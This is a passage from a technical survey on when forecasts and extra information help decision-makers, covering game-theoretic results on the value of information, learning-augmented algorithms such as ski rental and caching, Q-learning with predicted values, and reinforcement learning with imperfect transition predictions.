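| Only the first player, and the second knows it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first player, in secret | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When nobody has seen the card, the second player does best by guessing the opposite color to the first player's guess. If the second player knows that the first has seen it, copying the guess is safer, and the first player's payoff falls from 3 to 2. Seeing the card helps the first player only if the second doesn't find out.

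In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that such examples compare two different games, because the other player's knowledge changes too. He embeds both situations in one larger game and shows that a player can't be worse off at equilibrium if only that player's information improves. This restores Good's conclusion, but a designer who gives agents a shared forecast usually changes what all of them know.

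In general, information can have almost any effect on the players. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples, some of them coordination games, in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. The exception is games in which the players have directly opposed rewards and share the same beliefs.

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. These are games where, with the better information, one possible combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is a Nash equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. They also prove that for any set of possible payoffs without such a combination, there is a game in which some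 player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

A team whose members all receive the same reward meets this condition, because whatever is best for one member is best for all. But the result shows only that the best outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose two robots must meet at one of two doors, only one of which is unlocked. They get 10 if they meet at the unlocked door, 2 if they meet at the locked one and nothing if they separate. Without a forecast, they can earn 6 on average by always meeting at the left door. With a perfect forecast, they can earn 10 every time. But it is also an equilibrium for both to go to the door forecast to be locked, which earns only 2, because a robot that switches alone gets nothing. Learners would probably avoid this equilibrium in such a simple game, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

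### When nobody knows how reliable the forecast is

Computer scientists have studied predictions of unknown quality under the name "algorithms with predictions". *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of guarantee. Consistency limits how badly an algorithm can perform when the prediction is exact, and robustness limits how badly it can perform when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong. Smoothness describes how the limit changes as the prediction error grows.

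Their main example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them, here for 10, without knowing how many days of skiing remain. A skier who ignores forecasts can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. One who fully trusts the forecast buys immediately if it is for ten days or more, and otherwise never buys. A more cautious skier might buy on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one. The table compares the highest cost under each rule with the lowest possible cost in hindsight.

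| Rule | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Trust it partly | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| Follow it blindly | 1 time | No limit |

The cautious rule is robust, but its worst case is worse than using no forecast. Zhao and colleagues stress that a robustness guarantee allows this, so the guarantee doesn't mean that an estimate is at least as good as none. Based on these worst-case figures, partial trust is better on average only if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time.

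An even simpler way to trust a forecast partly is to follow it at random. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) studies recommendations that are bad with some fixed probability and, when bad, as harmful as possible. Its algorithm follows each recommendation with probability τ and otherwise does what an ordinary algorithm would do. In the choice between A and B, τ = 0.5 halves both the harm and the benefit of always following the forecast, giving a success rate of 0.65 when q = 0.6 and 0.75 when q = 0.8.

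The trade-off can be more favorable in longer tasks. Dallot and colleagues apply the method to caching, where a computer with room for a limited number of pages must choose which one to remove when it needs another. With room for 1,000 pages, the ordinary algorithm is guaranteed to load at most about 15 times as many pages as the optimum. With τ = 0.5, the limit is 4 times the optimum if the recommendations are always good and about 30 times if they are always bad. Apart from a fixed number of extra loads, these limits also hold for any stretch of the task, which is useful if the forecast's accuracy changes partway through.

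### Which errors mislead a Q-learner

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, extend this approach to reinforcement learning. Their agent starts with a prediction Q̃ of the optimal Q-values. To benefit fully, it needs predictions that don't underestimate the best action a* in any state:

Q̃(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*)

They call such predictions a distillation of Q*, and their full theorem also allows small violations. A worse action is misleading only if its predicted value is at least as high as the best action's true value. Consider a choice between three actions in a single state:

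| Action | True value | Predicted value | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.95 | Harmless, because the best action still looks good |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | Harmless, because Y still looks worse than 0.9 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.92 | Misleading until the agent has tried Z enough |

The agent generally picks the action with the highest predicted value, after adjusting any prediction that its own experience contradicts. Repeated attempts at Z therefore lower Z's predicted value until X's is higher. The agent never needs to try Y, even though the prediction for Y has the largest error.

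Underestimating the best action is more dangerous. If the prediction for X were 0.6 and the others were exact, the agent would keep choosing Z and never discover its mistake. With a single state, the algorithm therefore ignores the predictions and explores for a share λ of its steps. With many states, errors can accumulate from step to step, so the agent decides separately in each state when to stop exploring.

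Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the agent takes T steps in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Golowich and Moitra prove these limits on regret:

- for arbitrary predictions, √(SATH¹⁰/λ)
- for predictions that don't underestimate the best action, √(λSATH¹⁰) + √(|F|TH⁵)

The "fooling set" F contains the misleading actions and any best actions whose predicted values are too high. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the limit for arbitrary predictions by ten and divides the first term of the limit for good predictions by ten. The second term doesn't depend on λ, so misleading actions still take time to rule out.

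The trade-off is easier to see in their version with a single state, where the limits are √(AT/λ) and √(λAT) + √(|G|T). G contains only the misleading actions. With 100 actions, a million steps and one misleading action, the limits are:

| | Arbitrary predictions | Good predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No use of predictions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| λ = 0.25 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| λ = 0.01 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

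On these figures, λ = 0.01 is worthwhile only if the chance of good predictions is above about 92%. With λ = 0.25, a chance of 71% is enough. The figures are upper limits on the agent's losses, so its actual losses could be much smaller and the break-even points could be different.

The limits for larger problems are mainly useful for showing how regret scales. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and λ = 0.01, the limit for arbitrary predictions exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has taken about 400 trillion steps. Golowich and Moitra also give a version where the designer sets an acceptable regret instead of λ, because the designer usually can't calculate how much regret a particular λ would lead to.

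The number of wrong predictions is a poor measure of how useful the predictions are. Suppose that one of 100 actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0.995. If the prediction is 0.995 for every action, 99 predictions are exact, but together they don't show which action is best. Regret is then on the order of 100/0.005 = 20,000, as it would be without predictions. If the only wrong prediction is instead for one of the worse actions, regret falls to around 1/0.005 = 200.

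An average error would not show this difference. Predictions can still help without meeting the condition exactly. UCBVI-Shaped has a similar requirement, and in its noise test even the noisiest forecast was better than none.

### The cost of checking a forecast

Ideally, an agent would check the forecast first and use it only if it was accurate. Lyu, Jiang and Cheung (2025), in *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices*, prove that this check can cost about as much as learning without a forecast. Their agent receives a predicted probability for every possible transition and can sample any state and action in a simulator. To find a policy within ε of the best return, the best methods without a prediction need about

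N / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, where N is the number of combinations of state and action. Suppose an algorithm needs substantially fewer when the prediction is exactly right. Lyu and colleagues show that, with the same prediction and the same number of samples, it must then fail in some other environment. The two environments have almost identical transition probabilities but different best policies, so the agent needs many samples to tell them apart. With N = 100, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 million samples, and the probabilities in the two environments differ by only about 0.001.

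This is consistent with Golowich and Moitra's result. The theorem rules out getting the improvement without a worse limit for bad predictions, and their algorithm does have a worse limit.

Predictions can still improve algorithms based on primal-dual optimization. The best previous guarantee for these algorithms was N/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), or 100 million samples in the example. Lyu and colleagues' new algorithm of this kind uses the prediction to anticipate its next update, and doesn't need to know how accurate the prediction is. If the 100 combinations come from 20 states with 5 actions each, and the errors in any row of predicted probabilities add up to at most 0.1, its guarantee is about 20 million samples. With a useless prediction, the guarantee returns to 100 million. Even 20 million is twice what the best methods need without a prediction, so the result is better evidence that the algorithm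 uses predictions safely than that designers should use them.

### Forecasts of what will actually happen

Those predictions describe how the environment behaves on average. A forecast of specific future events can help more, because an agent that knows every probability still doesn't know which outcomes will occur. Suppose each of two actions gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of the other. An agent that knows only the probabilities receives 0.5 on average. If it learns both rewards before choosing, it receives 0.75 on average, because at least one action gives a reward of 1 three times out of four.

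This is Good's inequality again, with the average of the best choices on one side and the best average choice on the other. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions*, call the difference the Bellman–Jensen gap when it builds up over many steps. They compare an agent that receives imperfect forecasts of the next K steps with one that knows the entire future, and split the largest possible loss into three parts:

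- The loss from not seeing beyond K steps shrinks roughly as γᴷ√K.
- The loss from forecast errors is at most about ε/(1 − γ)² if the error is ε at every step.
- The remaining loss comes from actions whose results the forecast doesn't cover.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 at every step can lower the return by up to about 0.9, out of a maximum of 10. Looking further ahead doesn't increase this limit, because later errors count for less.

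Lu, Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated wind farm, where the operator charges and discharges a battery to avoid penalties for supplying too much or too little power. Forecasts of one to four steps all reduced costs compared with no forecast, and the first step brought the largest gain. The savings fell roughly linearly as the errors grew. Longer forecasts saved more when they were accurate but lost their advantage faster. Even with a relative error of 30%, all four forecast lengths did better than no forecast.

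The conditions were close to those Good's argument requires. The method uses forecasts to estimate what will happen and doesn't add them to the reward. It also samples many forecasts in advance to learn what they are typically like. The wind doesn't respond to the operator's plans, whereas a partner that is still learning might.
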